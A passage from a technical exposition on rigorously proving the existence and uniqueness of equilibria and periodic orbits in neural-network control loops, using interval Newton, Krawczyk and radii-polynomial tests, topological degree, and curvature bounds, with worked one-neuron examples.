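N = 1.9 + 0.01248/[0.793, 0.859], which lies in [1.9145, 1.9158].

This is inside [1.8, 2.0], so the loop has exactly one equilibrium there. Repeating the calculation on [1.9145, 1.9158] locates it to within 10⁻⁷.

Kapela and Zgliczyński used the test on an orbit in which three equal masses follow one another around a figure eight. They reduced the problem to two equations for one body's initial velocity. Given a square with a half-width of 10⁻⁶, the test returned a rectangle less than 10⁻⁸ wide in each direction. An earlier proof had shown that the orbit exists, but not that it is locally unique.

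### Krawczyk

With several variables, interval Newton has to invert an interval matrix or solve linear equations with interval coefficients. The Krawczyk test needs only multiplication by an ordinary matrix A. It computes

K = c − A f(c) + (I − AJ)(X − c).

If A is invertible and K lies in the interior of X, without touching its boundary, then X contains exactly one equilibrium. As with interval Newton, any equilibrium in X also lies in K, so if K and X do not overlap, X contains none.

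The proof combines both fixed-point theorems:

1. Take any x and y in X. The mean value theorem, applied to each component of f, gives f(x) − f(y) = M(x − y) for some matrix M in J. Therefore T(x) − T(y) = (I − AM)(x − y).
2. Setting y = c shows that T(x) lies in K for every x in X. Since K lies inside X, T sends X into itself, and Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point. Because A is invertible, this point is an equilibrium.
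3. Let rᵢ be the half-width of X in coordinate i, and let bᵢⱼ be the entries of I − AM. The set (I − AM)(X − c) has half-width |bᵢ₁|r₁ + … + |bᵢₙ|rₙ in coordinate i. K is at least this wide and fits strictly inside X, so the sum is less than rᵢ.
4. Measure the distance between x and y by the largest of the ratios |xᵢ − yᵢ|/rᵢ. By steps 1 and 3, T shrinks every such distance by at least a fixed factor, so Banach's theorem makes the fixed point unique.

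Step 2 also explains the disjoint result. An equilibrium in X is its own image under T, so it must lie in K.

According to *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic* (Breiding, Rose and Timme, 2020), Krawczyk introduced the operator in 1969, and Moore recognized in 1977 that it could certify solutions. The paper gives much the same proof for complex numbers, where uniqueness needs a separate bound on I − AJ.

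For the one-neuron loop with A = 1.2, the interval 1 − 1.2 × [0.793, 0.859] lies within ±0.049. Multiplying it by [−0.1, 0.1] gives at most ±0.0049, and the centre is 1.9 + 1.2 × 0.01248 = 1.91498. So K lies in [1.9100, 1.9199], again inside [1.8, 2.0]. K is about eight times as wide as the interval Newton result because it uses the single number A in place of the inverse of every slope in J.

A successful Krawczyk test can be reported with only a few numbers. *Scalar-Stepsize Nonuniform Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (2026) uses one with nine unknowns to prove that a reinforcement-learning algorithm has a particular orbit. The box has a half-width of 10⁻³⁰. At its centre, no equation is off by more than 7.1 × 10⁻⁴³. A magnifies that error by a factor of at most 12.3, and the norm of I − AJ is at most 2.4 × 10⁻²⁵. Every point of K is therefore within 8.7 × 10⁻⁴² of the centre, far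 inside the box.

### The radii polynomial

Interval Newton and Krawczyk both need a box before they start. The radii polynomial test leaves the size of the region as an unknown r and solves for it. It needs a guess c, an approximate inverse A, a way of measuring length (a norm), and three bounds:

- Y is at least ‖A f(c)‖, the distance that T moves the guess.
- Z₁ is at least ‖I − A Df(c)‖, the error of A as an inverse.
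- Z₂ bounds how fast the Jacobian changes: ‖A(Df(x) − Df(c))‖ ≤ Z₂‖x − c‖ for every x within some distance R of c.

These define the quadratic

p(r) = Y + (Z₁ − 1)r + Z₂r².

If p(r) is negative for some positive r ≤ R, exactly one equilibrium lies within distance r of c.

The proof uses only Banach's theorem. In the ball of radius r around c, the Jacobian of T has norm at most Z₁ + Z₂r, so T sends each point of the ball to within Y + (Z₁ + Z₂r)r of c. When p(r) < 0, this bound is less than r, so T maps the ball into itself. Dividing by r also gives Z₁ + Z₂r < 1, so T is a contraction on the ball.

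For the one-neuron loop with c = 1.9 and A = 1.2, Y is 0.0150 and Z₁ is 0.0055. The second derivative of f is at most 0.393 on [1.8, 2.0], so Z₂ = 0.472 with R = 0.1. The quadratic is

p(r) = 0.0150 − 0.9945r + 0.472r².

The test expression is negative for radii r from 0.0153 up to the limit of 0.1. The smallest of these radii places the equilibrium in [1.8847, 1.9153], and the largest shows that it is the only equilibrium in [1.8, 2.0].

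A cruder bound can extend the uniqueness region further. The absolute value of the second derivative of f never exceeds 1.54 on the real line, so Z₂ = 1.85 is valid for every R. The quadratic p is then negative between r = 0.0156 and 0.52, which proves that the loop has no other equilibrium between 1.38 and 2.42. In general, p has two positive roots whenever Z₁ < 1 and 4YZ₂ < (1 − Z₁)², so an accurate guess (a small Y) can make up for strong curvature (a large Z₂).

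*A Framework for the Numerical Computation and a Posteriori Verification* (2016) presents the test as a refinement of the Newton–Kantorovich theorem, a classical result on when Newton's method converges. *Rigorous numerics for ill-posed PDEs* (2015), which deals with infinitely many unknowns, replaces the Jacobian with a simpler operator and adds a bound, Z₀, on the error of A as an approximate inverse of that operator. Hénot and Takayasu (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Dynamical Systems*, use a single bound Z on ‖I − A Df(x)‖ over a ball of radius R chosen in advance. Their test succeeds if Z < 1 and Y/(1 − Z) ≤ R. They note that with finitely many unknowns, Z < 1 already implies that A is invertible, so this needs no separate check.

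Hénot and Takayasu demonstrate this version on the Shimizu–Morioka system, a set of three differential equations with chaotic solutions. It has an equilibrium at (√0.45, 0, 1), but they treat this as unknown. They approximate the equilibrium with Newton's method, then use interval arithmetic to show that Y is below 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ and, on a ball ten times that size, Z is below 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The true equilibrium therefore lies within 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the computed one. Kuehn and Queirolo (2022), in *Computer Validation of Neural Network Dynamics*, apply the radii polynomial to recurrent neural networks.

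### What each test costs and what each outcome means

| Test | What it computes | Where it places the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Interval Newton | f(c), the Jacobian over X, an interval inverse | [1.9145, 1.9158] |
| Krawczyk | f(c), the Jacobian over X, an approximate inverse | [1.9100, 1.9199] |
| Radii polynomial | f(c), the Jacobian at c, its rate of change, an approximate inverse | [1.8847, 1.9153] |

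The radii polynomial gives the widest interval here because it keeps only the distance from the guess, not the direction. Its third bound also requires the Jacobian to change gradually, but a ReLU network's Jacobian jumps at the kinks. The Krawczyk test is popular because it is easy to program. *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* (2026) rates it as less powerful than the Hansen–Sengupta test, a form of interval Newton that narrows one coordinate at a time. The paper rates a version based on interval Gaussian elimination as more powerful still.

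A result that does not overlap X proves that X contains no equilibrium. For example, with X = [1.6, 1.8] and c = 1.7, interval Newton gives about [1.915, 1.945], which does not overlap X. This does not prove that an equilibrium lies in [1.915, 1.945], because the slopes used in the calculation are valid only on X.

When N or K partly overlaps X, any equilibrium in X must lie in the overlap, so Kapela and Zgliczyński's algorithm takes the overlap as the new box and repeats the test. On [1.916, 2.116], which just misses the equilibrium, interval Newton leaves an overlap of about [1.916, 1.9194]. A second pass on that smaller interval gives a result disjoint from it.

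If the result covers all of X, or if J contains a matrix with no inverse, the test is inconclusive, and X may contain no equilibrium, one, or several. For example, the interval [0.8, 2.0] contains exactly one equilibrium, but interval Newton is inconclusive there because the slope is negative at 0.8 and positive at 2.0. The usual remedy is to try a smaller box or a better guess.

A box can also be so small that it misses the equilibrium or rounding errors push K outside it. Breiding and colleagues find the right size hard to choose in advance. They set each half-width to the corresponding entry of A f(c) times a safety factor, which is nearly 10,000 in standard double precision. If the test still fails, they repeat it with more digits of precision. Hénot and Takayasu use a safety factor of only 10 for their small system.

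When the test is run on many guesses, any two certified boxes that do not overlap contain different equilibria. Breiding and colleagues certified 92,752 distinct solutions of a system of equations from the design of mechanical linkages, 16 more than an earlier numerical study reported. That number is a lower bound, because certifying the solutions found does not rule out others.

### Degenerate equilibria

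Halving the gain of the one-neuron controller, so that u = −tanh(x), gives the loop x' = f(x) = x − tanh(x). Its only equilibrium is 0, because |tanh(x)| < |x| for every other x. The slope of f is tanh²(x), which is zero at 0, so this equilibrium is degenerate, meaning that the Jacobian has no inverse there.

No Newton-type test can succeed on an interval that contains this equilibrium. Interval Newton would have to divide by an interval that contains zero. In the Krawczyk test, the interval 1 − AJ contains 1 for any A, so K contains a shifted copy of X and cannot fit strictly inside X. The radii polynomial test requires the slope of T to have absolute value below 1, but the slope at 0 is exactly 1.

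The same holds with more variables. If Df(x) has no inverse, some nonzero vector v satisfies Df(x)v = 0. Then (I − A Df(x))v = v, so T does not shrink distances in the direction of v. A successful test therefore also proves that the equilibrium is not degenerate.

The number of equilibria near a degenerate one can change with an arbitrarily small change in the network. For example, raising the gain from 1 to 1.01 turns the single equilibrium into three, at 0 and about ±0.173. Even a better test based on enclosures would cover slightly different functions along with the intended one, so it could not certify a count that those functions don't share.

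A near-degenerate equilibrium can be proved to be the only one in a region, but only if the region is small. At a gain of 1.01, the slope at 0 is −0.01, and the slope stays negative only within ±0.0998. That range is ±0.88 at a gain of 2 and about ±0.01 at a gain of 1.0001.

Trained weights are unlikely to produce an exactly degenerate equilibrium by accident, but symmetry can force one. If neither the plant nor the controller depends on a vehicle's position, every position at which it can rest is an equilibrium. These equilibria form a continuous set, so the Jacobian is not invertible at any of them. The delay equation in *Star-shaped periodic solutions of a system of delay differential equations* (2026) has a whole circle of equilibria for the same reason. Fixing the free quantity before running the test avoids this problem. Kapela and Zgliczyński, for example, fixed the orientation and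 size of the three-body orbit, since rotating or rescaling it gives another solution.

When a degenerate equilibrium arises as a parameter varies, higher derivatives can determine how many equilibria there are. In *Period doubling in the Rössler system*, Wilczak and Zgliczyński (2007) faced this problem at parameter values where a periodic orbit gives rise to another of twice its period. They used Liapunov–Schmidt reduction, which identifies the one direction in which the Jacobian is singular and solves for the other coordinates in terms of that one. This leaves a single equation in one variable and the parameter. They then divided out the known solution and used the signs of higher derivatives to determine the shape of the remaining solution curve.

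The one-neuron loop already has a single variable, so only the second half is needed. With gain k, the equation is x − k tanh(x) = 0, and x = 0 solves it for every k. Any other solution satisfies k = x/tanh(x). The right-hand side approaches 1 as x approaches 0 and grows as x moves away from 0 in either direction. So the loop has one equilibrium when k ≤ 1 and three when k > 1.

### Existence from topological degree

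At gain 1, proving only that an equilibrium exists does not require slopes. Since f(−1) is about −0.238 and f(1) is about 0.238, f must be zero somewhere in between. Topological degree extends this sign-change argument to several variables.

The degree of f on a box is an integer that depends only on the values of f on the box's boundary, and it is defined whenever f is nonzero there. With one variable, it is half the difference between the signs of f at the two ends, so here it is (1 − (−1))/2 = 1. With two variables, it is the number of times the arrow f(x) turns anticlockwise as x goes once anticlockwise around the boundary. If the degree is not zero, the box contains at least one equilibrium.

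Franck and Ratschan (2012), in *Effective Topological Degree Computation Based on Interval Arithmetic*, compute the degree for any number of variables. Their program divides the boundary into boxes until interval arithmetic shows that, on each box, some component of f keeps a constant sign. They prove that these signs determine the degree. The program then repeatedly reduces the dimension of the problem until it only has to add up signs at points. The function f must be continuous but need not be differentiable, so the method allows kinks.

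One example is the vector field with components x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂. Its only equilibrium is the origin, where the whole Jacobian is zero, so every Newton-type test fails. But the vector makes two full turns as the point goes once around the region's boundary, so the degree is 2 and the region must contain an equilibrium.

A nonzero degree does not give the number of equilibria. If none is degenerate, the degree is the number of equilibria where the Jacobian determinant is positive minus the number where it is negative. On [−3, 3], the original one-neuron loop has three equilibria, with positive, negative and positive slopes, so its degree is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The degree is also 1 at gain 1, where the loop has only one equilibrium. As *Proving the existence of loops in robot trajectories* (2017) explains, a degree of 1 or −1 proves uniqueness if the Jacobian is invertible throughout the region,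 but that condition fails at a degenerate equilibrium. Uniqueness then needs another argument. At gain 1, the slope tanh²(x) is positive everywhere except at 0, so f is strictly increasing and has at most one zero.

A degree of zero does not show whether the region contains an equilibrium. The loop x' = f(x) = x² has an equilibrium at 0, but f is positive at both ends of [−1, 1], so the degree is 0. Adding 10⁻¹² to f removes the equilibrium without changing either sign, so no method that uses only the boundary signs can detect whether one exists.

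Older tests can also prove that a box contains a zero. Miranda's test requires each component of f to have opposite signs on a pair of opposite faces of the box, which implies a degree of 1 or −1. Borsuk's test is stronger, and its hypotheses imply an odd degree. Computing the degree itself also works when the degree is even and nonzero, but the work grows quickly with dimension. For the many-variable version of the example with degree 2, Franck and Ratschan's program divided the boundary into 832 boxes in dimension 5 and 109,568 in dimension 10. Most of their computations on boxes that contained a zero finished in reasonable time only up to about ten dimensions.

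## Kinks and curvature in neural networks

Newton-type tests assume that f has a continuous Jacobian, and they succeed only on boxes where the Jacobian varies little. A ReLU network violates the continuity assumption at its kinks, while a tanh network satisfies it but can have slopes that change so quickly that the tests work only on very small boxes.

### Derivatives at a kink

Every ReLU network is Lipschitz, which means that the distance between two outputs is at most some constant K times the distance between the inputs. A Lipschitz function has a Jacobian at almost every point. For the remaining points, Frank Clarke defined a generalised Jacobian. At a point x, it is the set of all limits of Jacobians at differentiable points approaching x, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For ReLU at 0, the limits are 0 and 1, so the generalised derivative is the interval [0, 1].

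These sets obey a mean value theorem, which is the starting point of *Numerical validation of solutions of linear complementarity problems* (Alefeld, Chen and Potra, 1999). For any x and y in a box X, f(x) − f(y) = M(x − y), where M is a weighted average of generalised Jacobians at points of X. The proof of the Krawczyk test uses no other property of the Jacobian, so the test still holds if J is an interval matrix that contains all these M. Giving each unstable ReLU the slope interval [0, 1] produces such a J. Kearfott's *On Existence and Uniqueness Verification for Non-Smooth Functions* states the corresponding theorem for interval Newton. As before, neither test can succeed if J contains a matrix with no inverse.

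### The saturated controller

Many actuators clip their input. Let sat(x) be x clipped to [−1, 1], which two ReLUs can compute:

sat(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1.

The plant x' = x + u with the controller u = −2 sat(x) has the closed-loop dynamics f(x) = x − 2 sat(x). The function f(x) equals −x between −1 and 1, x − 2 above 1, and x + 2 below −1. The equilibria are 0 and ±2.

The interval [1.5, 2.5] contains no kink, and the slope there is exactly 1. Starting from c = 1.9, interval Newton gives N = 1.9 + 0.1/1 = 2, a single point. The test is exact in one step on any box that lies within one linear piece.

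On [0.5, 1.5], the slope jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 1. The derivative enclosure is [−1, 1], which contains zero, so the test is inconclusive. A smaller box does not help as long as it contains the kink. For a smooth function, the derivative enclosure narrows as the box shrinks, but Kearfott points out that the width due to a kink stays the same.

Bounds on the values of f still show that [0.5, 1.5] contains no equilibrium. Plain interval arithmetic gives [−1.5, 0.5] on the whole interval, but it excludes zero on each of [0.5, 0.75], [0.75, 1] and [1, 1.5]. Linear bounds work without splitting the interval. On [0.5, 1.5], f(x) = −x + 2 ReLU(x − 1), and replacing the ReLU with its upper line cancels the x terms and leaves f(x) ≤ −0.5. The slopes can also be used to bound f. Since f(1) = −1 and no slope is larger than 1 in size, f cannot reach zero at any distance less than 1 from x = 1, so there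 is no equilibrium strictly between 0 and 2.

### Slopes from a fixed centre

An interval slope of f over X, with a fixed centre c, is a set S such that, for every x in X, f(x) − f(c) = M(x − c) for some M in S. This is a weaker requirement than the one on the derivative enclosure, which has to work for every pair of points in X. *Interval Extensions of Non-Smooth Functions for Global Optimization and Nonlinear Systems Solvers* (Kearfott, 1996) gives rules for computing slopes through absolute values and maxima. These rules apply to ReLU, which is the maximum of zero and its input.

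Take the saturated loop on X = [0.8, 2.6] with c = 1.7. The derivative enclosure is again [−1, 1]. Seen from 1.7, however, the slope is 1 for every x above the kink and falls only to 0.556 at x = 0.8. With A = 1, the Krawczyk formula gives

K = 1.7 + 0.3 + [0, 0.444] × [−0.9, 0.9] = [1.6, 2.4].

This lies inside X, so X contains an equilibrium, and every equilibrium in X lies in [1.6, 2.4]. That smaller interval has no kink, so applying the ordinary test there proves that the equilibrium is unique.

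The main example of Alefeld and colleagues, the function min(x, 1 − x), is the right half of this loop up to scale and sign. They prove that the derivative version fails on every box containing the kink, whatever matrix A it uses, and that the slope version succeeds when the box extends far enough to one side. Their theorem for slopes gives existence or exclusion but not uniqueness, because slopes are taken only between c and other points.

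### Equilibria on a kink

The simplest way to deal with kinks is to avoid them. Cyranka and colleagues' simulator returns an error whenever an interval contains a non-smooth point, so a run that finishes without an error proves that the function is smooth on the box. They typically start with a box of radius 10⁻⁴ and shrink it if it contains a kink or the derivative varies too much.

Shrinking the box cannot help if the equilibrium lies on a kink. In a network with generic biases, this would be a coincidence. But some designers omit the biases so that the network outputs exactly zero at the origin. In a ReLU network without biases, every first-layer neuron switches at the origin, so the intended equilibrium lies on all of their kinks.

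With one state variable, the tests can succeed if the slopes on the two sides of the kink have the same sign. Kearfott's example is |x² − x| − 2x + 2, which has a zero at 1 with slope −3 on the left and −1 on the right. Starting from [0.7, 1.1], interval Newton with slopes proved existence at the third step and narrowed the interval to a width of 10⁻⁶ after nine. On average, the width shrank by a roughly constant factor per step, whereas at a smooth zero the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step.

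If the two slopes have opposite signs, f touches zero without crossing it. For example, adding a bias of 1 to the saturated controller turns the loop near x = 1 into x' = |x − 1|. A bias of 0.99 gives two nearby equilibria, at 0.99 and 1.01, and a bias of 1.01 gives none. As with degenerate equilibria, a test cannot succeed if it also encloses slightly different functions. In one of Kearfott's test problems, with two unknowns and 13 solutions, one equation touches zero in this way at every solution. His program isolated each solution in its own box but did not verify uniqueness in any of them.

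With several variables, the condition concerns matrices. Clarke (1976), in *On the Inverse Function Theorem*, extended the classical theorem to Lipschitz functions. As Behr and Dolzmann (2023), in *A Note on Clarke’s Generalized Jacobian for the Inverse of Bi-Lipschitz Maps*, state the result, f is invertible near a point if its generalised Jacobian there contains no singular matrix. An equilibrium at such a point is the only one nearby. An interval test may still fail to prove it. Consider the loop

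x₁' = x₁ + ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂), x₂' = x₂ + ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂).

Its only equilibrium is the origin, because subtracting the equations gives x₁ = x₂, which makes the ReLU zero. If d is the slope of the ReLU, the Jacobian has rows (1 + 2d, −2d) and (2d, 1 − 2d), and its determinant is 1 for every d, so Clarke's condition holds. But an interval matrix lets the four entries vary independently, over [1, 3], [−2, 0], [0, 2] and [−1, 1]. This interval matrix contains the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), which has no inverse, so the test is inconclusive on every box around the origin. This is the dependency problem again. Smaller boxes do not reduce it here, but treating the two linear pieces separately avoids it.

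Topological degree can also prove that a zero exists at a kink. Kearfott used it on three equations whose common zero lies on a kink. The Jacobian enclosure contained singular matrices, but he found a degree of −1, and a nonzero degree proves existence. This took little computation because he assumed that f is nearly linear on a small box. The computation failed when he changed one slope on one side of the kink from 1 to 10, which made the assumption false. A full search of the boundary would not need the assumption, but it takes much more computation.

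### A continuum of equilibria

Halving the gain of the saturated controller, so that u = −sat(x), gives x' = x − sat(x). Between −1 and 1, the controller exactly cancels the plant's dynamics. Every point of [−1, 1] is therefore an equilibrium, so no proof of a unique equilibrium can exist.

The slope test still passes. On X = [−3, 3] with the centre at the right end, c = 3, f(c) is 2 and the slopes lie in [0.5, 1]. With A = 1,

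K = 3 − 2 + [0, 0.5] × [−6, 0] = [−2, 1],

which is inside X. The test correctly proves that X contains at least one equilibrium. Someone who took it as a proof of uniqueness would be wrong by infinitely many.

Such a continuum exists only when the weights satisfy an exact equality. At a gain of 1.01, the saturated loop has three equilibria, at 0 and ±1.01, and at a gain of 0.99 it has only one, at 0. The tanh loop has no such continuum at any gain k, because x − k tanh(x) has a convergent power series around every point, and a one-variable function with this property cannot be zero along an interval unless it is zero everywhere.

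### How curvature shrinks the provable region

For smooth networks, the limiting quantity is the second derivative, which enters the radii polynomial test through Z₂. Kuehn and Queirolo compute Z₂ for tanh networks by evaluating the second derivatives in interval arithmetic on a box of preset size. They then solve the quadratic for the smallest and largest radii at which the proof holds:

r = [1 − Z₁ ± √((1 − Z₁)² − 4YZ₂)] / (2Z₂).

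If the guess and A are nearly exact, Y and Z₁ are close to zero and the largest radius is about 1/Z₂. Doubling the curvature therefore halves the radius within which the test can prove uniqueness.

The second derivative of tanh is −2t(1 − t²), where t = tanh(x). Its absolute value peaks at 4/(3√3), or about 0.77, when t² = 1/3. Multiplying the input by k multiplies the second derivative by k², so the peak for tanh(kx) is about 0.77k².

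With the controller u = −2 tanh(kx), the slope at the equilibrium 0 is 1 − 2k, so applying the test there with an exact inverse gives Z₂ = 1.54k²/(2k − 1).

| k | Largest radius from the test | Distance at which the slope of f reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.218 |
| 100 | 0.0129 | 0.0334 |

No Newton-type test can work beyond the distance in the last column, so most of the shrinkage would occur with any such test. Using the global curvature bound reduces the distance by a further factor of 1.4 to 2.6.

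Curvature also limits how far off the guess may be. For k = 100, Y has to be below 0.0032. The classical condition, which *Real-number Computability from the Perspective of Computer Assisted Proofs in Analysis* (2017) states for Newton's method, allows twice that. *Exclusion regions for parameter-dependent systems of equations* (2018) cites a proof that the Krawczyk test with slopes always gives existence regions at least as large as those from the classical theorem. Newton's method in ordinary double precision usually gets many orders of magnitude closer than any of these limits require, so strong curvature rarely prevents a proof at one well-computed equilibrium. Covering a whole region takes much more computation when curvature is strong, because each box on which the test succeeds is small.

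### Weights and depth

Depth multiplies curvature. For one variable, the chain rule gives the second derivative of a composition g(h(x)) as

g″(h(x)) h′(x)² + g′(h(x)) h″(x).

With several variables, norms take the place of absolute values. If L and M bound the first and second derivatives, then

M(g∘h) ≤ M(g) L(h)² + L(g) M(h).

A tanh layer whose weight matrix has norm w has L ≤ w and M ≤ 0.77w². Applying the rule D − 1 times to D such layers gives a curvature bound of

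0.77 (w^(D+1) + w^(D+2) + … + w^(2D)).

For w = 2, the total is 3.1 with one layer, 18.5 with two, 86 with three and 370 with four. The network's Lipschitz bound is w^D, and the largest term in the total grows like the square of that bound. For w = 1, the total is only 0.77D.

The bound can be fairly close to the true value. With one neuron per layer, tanh(2 tanh(2x)) has a peak second derivative of about 13.3, and the bound is 18.5. In wide layers, the contributions of different neurons can partly cancel, and products of norms don't account for this. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) presents an algorithm that propagates provable second-derivative bounds through a network layer by layer.

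### Training for smoothness

A designer who wants provable equilibria can replace ReLU with a smooth activation such as softplus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β. Softplus exceeds ReLU by at most ln(2)/β, and its second derivative peaks at β/4. Halving the maximum gap therefore doubles the peak curvature, so smoothing replaces the problem of kinks with one of curvature. The smooth network must also be the one deployed, because the proof does not cover the ReLU original. Smoothing also gives up the ReLU network's finitely many linear pieces, on which Newton's test is exact.

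Limiting the weight norms during training lowers both the Lipschitz bound and the curvature bound, but the plant limits how small a stabilizing controller's Lipschitz constant can be. For example, to stabilize x' = x + u at 0, the controller's slope there must be less than −1, so a penalty that pushes the Lipschitz constant below 1 rules out every stabilizing controller.

Actuator limits also impose a minimum curvature. Suppose the controller's output is zero at the target, has a slope of size g there, and can never exceed U in magnitude. If its second derivative is at most M in magnitude, the slope needs a distance of at least g/M to fall to zero, and by then the output has reached at least g²/(2M). Since the output cannot exceed U, M must be at least g²/(2U). For u = −2 tanh(x), this minimum is 1 and the actual peak is 1.54, so training could reduce the peak by at most about a third without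 changing g or U. A network can have far more curvature than its task requires, and penalizing curvature during training is more useful in that case.

Curvature penalties can use either the local curvature at input points or a proved upper bound on the curvature. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) uses the local curvature. Low curvature at the training inputs does not guarantee low curvature between them, so a verifier would still have to compute its own bound. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) penalizes a proved upper bound, and reports a significant decrease in curvature "with little or no decrease" in performance. The bound of Entesari and colleagues can also serve as a penalty, and they tested it on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. All three works aim to make classifiers resist adversarial inputs. Training can often flatten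 a classifier's outputs without changing which class scores highest, but flattening a controller's response lowers its gain, so the same penalty may degrade a controller's performance more.

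## Proofs carried out on particular networks

Two studies have applied Newton-type tests to networks with hundreds of neurons. Both deal with periodic orbits, so each test has to locate more than a single equilibrium. Kuehn and Queirolo proved where periodic orbits branch off from an equilibrium in recurrent networks, which feed their output back in as input. Cyranka and colleagues proved that unwanted orbits exist in the control loops for a pendulum and for a pole on a cart.

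### Hopf bifurcations

Near an equilibrium, the Jacobian J determines how small displacements evolve. If Jv = μv for a nonzero vector v, then μ is an eigenvalue of J and v is its eigenvector. The real part of μ is the rate at which a displacement along v grows or decays, and the imaginary part is the rate at which it rotates. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs. At a Hopf bifurcation, one pair crosses the imaginary axis as a parameter changes, and the motion near the equilibrium switches between spiralling inwards and outwards. Under conditions given below, a small periodic orbit exists on one side of the crossing.

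The main example of Kuehn and Queirolo is a network of n units in continuous time,

x' = tanh(Ŵx), with Ŵ = W − Wᵀ + γI + P,

where tanh acts on each entry separately. W and the smaller matrix P have random entries, and γ is a number the designer chooses. All the eigenvalues of W − Wᵀ are imaginary, and γI shifts each of them by γ. Without P, every pair would therefore cross the axis together at γ = 0. P separates the crossings, so a network of n units can have up to n/2 bifurcations at different values of γ.

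To locate one, they write the eigenvalue as iλ and the eigenvector as v + iw, and solve

- φᵀv = 0 and φᵀw = 1
- f(x, γ) = 0
- Df(x, γ)v + λw = 0
- Df(x, γ)w − λv = 0

The second line makes x an equilibrium. The last two are the real and imaginary parts of the eigenvalue equation. Any multiple of an eigenvector is also an eigenvector, so the first line uses a fixed vector φ to select one of them. Without this line, the solutions would form a continuum, and no Newton-type test could succeed.

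The system has 3n + 2 equations and 3n + 2 unknowns (x, γ, λ, v and w). Newton's method gives an approximate solution, and the radii polynomial test, with the bounds Y, Z₁ and Z₂ computed for the whole system, is then used to prove that an exact solution exists nearby. The system contains the network's Jacobian, so Z₂ involves the network's third derivatives and the method needs a smooth activation.

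Kuehn and Queirolo applied this method to networks with 2 to 400 units. With 400 units, the system has 1,202 unknowns. Newton's method found 200 bifurcations, and the test validated 198 of them. One cause of failure they mention is that Ŵ is occasionally singular at the bifurcation. In a network of 20 units, they validated all 10 bifurcations. MatCont, a standard program for following bifurcations numerically, found only 9 because some were so close together.

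These numbers are weaker evidence about finding equilibria than they appear. The network has no biases and tanh(0) = 0, so x = 0 is an equilibrium for every γ and no search was needed. The Jacobian there is Ŵ, so each bifurcation value of γ is the negative of the real part of an eigenvalue of W − Wᵀ + P, which a verified eigenvalue routine could have enclosed directly. The formula for the three-layer example has no biases either. None of these networks was trained or connected to a plant.

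### Crossing speed and the first Lyapunov coefficient

A solution of the system above is only a candidate for a proper Hopf bifurcation. No eigenvalues other than the conjugate pair may lie on the imaginary axis, which Kuehn and Queirolo check with a verified eigenvalue routine. The pair must also cross the axis at nonzero speed as γ changes. They state that this is equivalent to a nonzero first Lyapunov coefficient, but standard theory treats these as two separate conditions. The coefficient is computed from the second and third derivatives of f at the bifurcation. If it is positive, the nonlinear terms push trajectories away from the equilibrium at the crossing, and if it is negative, they pull them in.

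A two-unit network without P is a counterexample to the claimed equivalence:

x₁' = tanh(γx₁ − x₂), x₂' = tanh(x₁ + γx₂).

Its eigenvalues at 0 are γ ± i, so they cross the axis at speed 1. Let u₁ and u₂ be the inputs of the two tanh functions, and let H = ln cosh(u₁) + ln cosh(u₂). Along any trajectory,

H' = γ(tanh²(u₁) + tanh²(u₂)).

At γ = 0, H is constant, and every trajectory except the equilibrium follows a closed curve. At any other γ, H keeps rising or keeps falling, so no periodic orbit exists on either side of the crossing, even though the crossing has nonzero speed. The first Lyapunov coefficient is 0.

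The slip does not affect the main example, where γ enters only through γI. The crossing speed there is always exactly 1, and the paper computes the coefficient separately. In two of the further examples, the parameter changes a single entry of the weight matrix, and in another it enters all three layers. The speed could be zero in these three examples, and the paper does not report checking whether it is.

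Kuehn and Queirolo also report that every coefficient they computed was positive, which makes the new orbits unstable. But in a network of this type where Ŵ has rows (γ + 0.5, −2) and (1, γ − 0.5), the coefficient at γ = 0 is about −0.11, and a stable orbit appears for small positive γ. In the large networks, the sign can affect the new orbit's stability only at the first crossing. At every later crossing, at least one other pair of eigenvalues already has a positive real part, so the new orbit is unstable.

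The Hopf theorem guarantees orbits only for γ sufficiently close to the bifurcation and does not specify how close. Kuehn and Queirolo followed the orbits farther with MatCont, but those numerical continuations do not prove that the orbits exist.

### A periodic orbit as a zero of one large map

Cyranka and colleagues work in discrete time and prove orbits directly, at full size. An orbit of period m is a list of m states in which the loop's map g sends each state to the next and the last back to the first. They put all these conditions into one map:

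G(x₁, …, xₘ) = (x₁ − g(xₘ), x₂ − g(x₁), …, xₘ − g(xₘ₋₁)).

The zeros of G are the orbits. If the pendulum turns full circles, the first entry also includes a multiple of 2π for the angle. With p state variables, G has mp unknowns, and a Newton-type test can prove that G has exactly one zero near a guess.

An equilibrium repeated m times is also a zero of G. *A Practical Guide to Rigorously Locate Periodic Orbits in Discrete Dynamics* (Alonso Mozo, Hénot and Lappicy, 2025) explains the same method and adds a check that uses the error bound from the proof to show that the m points are distinct.

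A small example is the one-neuron loop under Euler's method with step h = 3, whose state alternates between about 0.79 and −0.79. Its map is g(x) = 4x − 6 tanh(x). At the guess (0.79, −0.79), the Jacobian of G has rows (1, −0.601) and (−0.601, 1). Taking A as its inverse and measuring distance by the larger coordinate gives Y = 0.0003, a negligible Z₁ and Z₂ = 11.6. The radii polynomial is negative from r = 0.00031 to r = 0.085, so exactly one zero of G has both its points within 0.085 of the guess. These points have opposite signs, so the period is 2, not 1.

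The proof can fail even when the guess is good, because the period of a cycle in the continuous-time loop need not be a whole number of steps. The simulated state may then circle forever without returning exactly to an earlier value. When the first formulation fails, Cyranka and colleagues treat the step size h as another unknown and add a linear equation to keep the number of equations equal to the number of unknowns. A successful proof then shows that an orbit exists at a step size close to the intended one.

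### Finding candidates

A Newton-type test needs a candidate, and random simulation may miss a rare bad trajectory. Cyranka and colleagues therefore search for starting states from which the controller performs as badly as possible. They measure performance with a penalty at each step, which for the pendulum is the negative of the reward. For the cart-pole, the penalty is −cos θ plus half the sum of the squared velocities of the cart and the pole, where θ is the pole's angle from upright. Including the velocities lets the search detect controllers that balance the pole while the cart speeds away.

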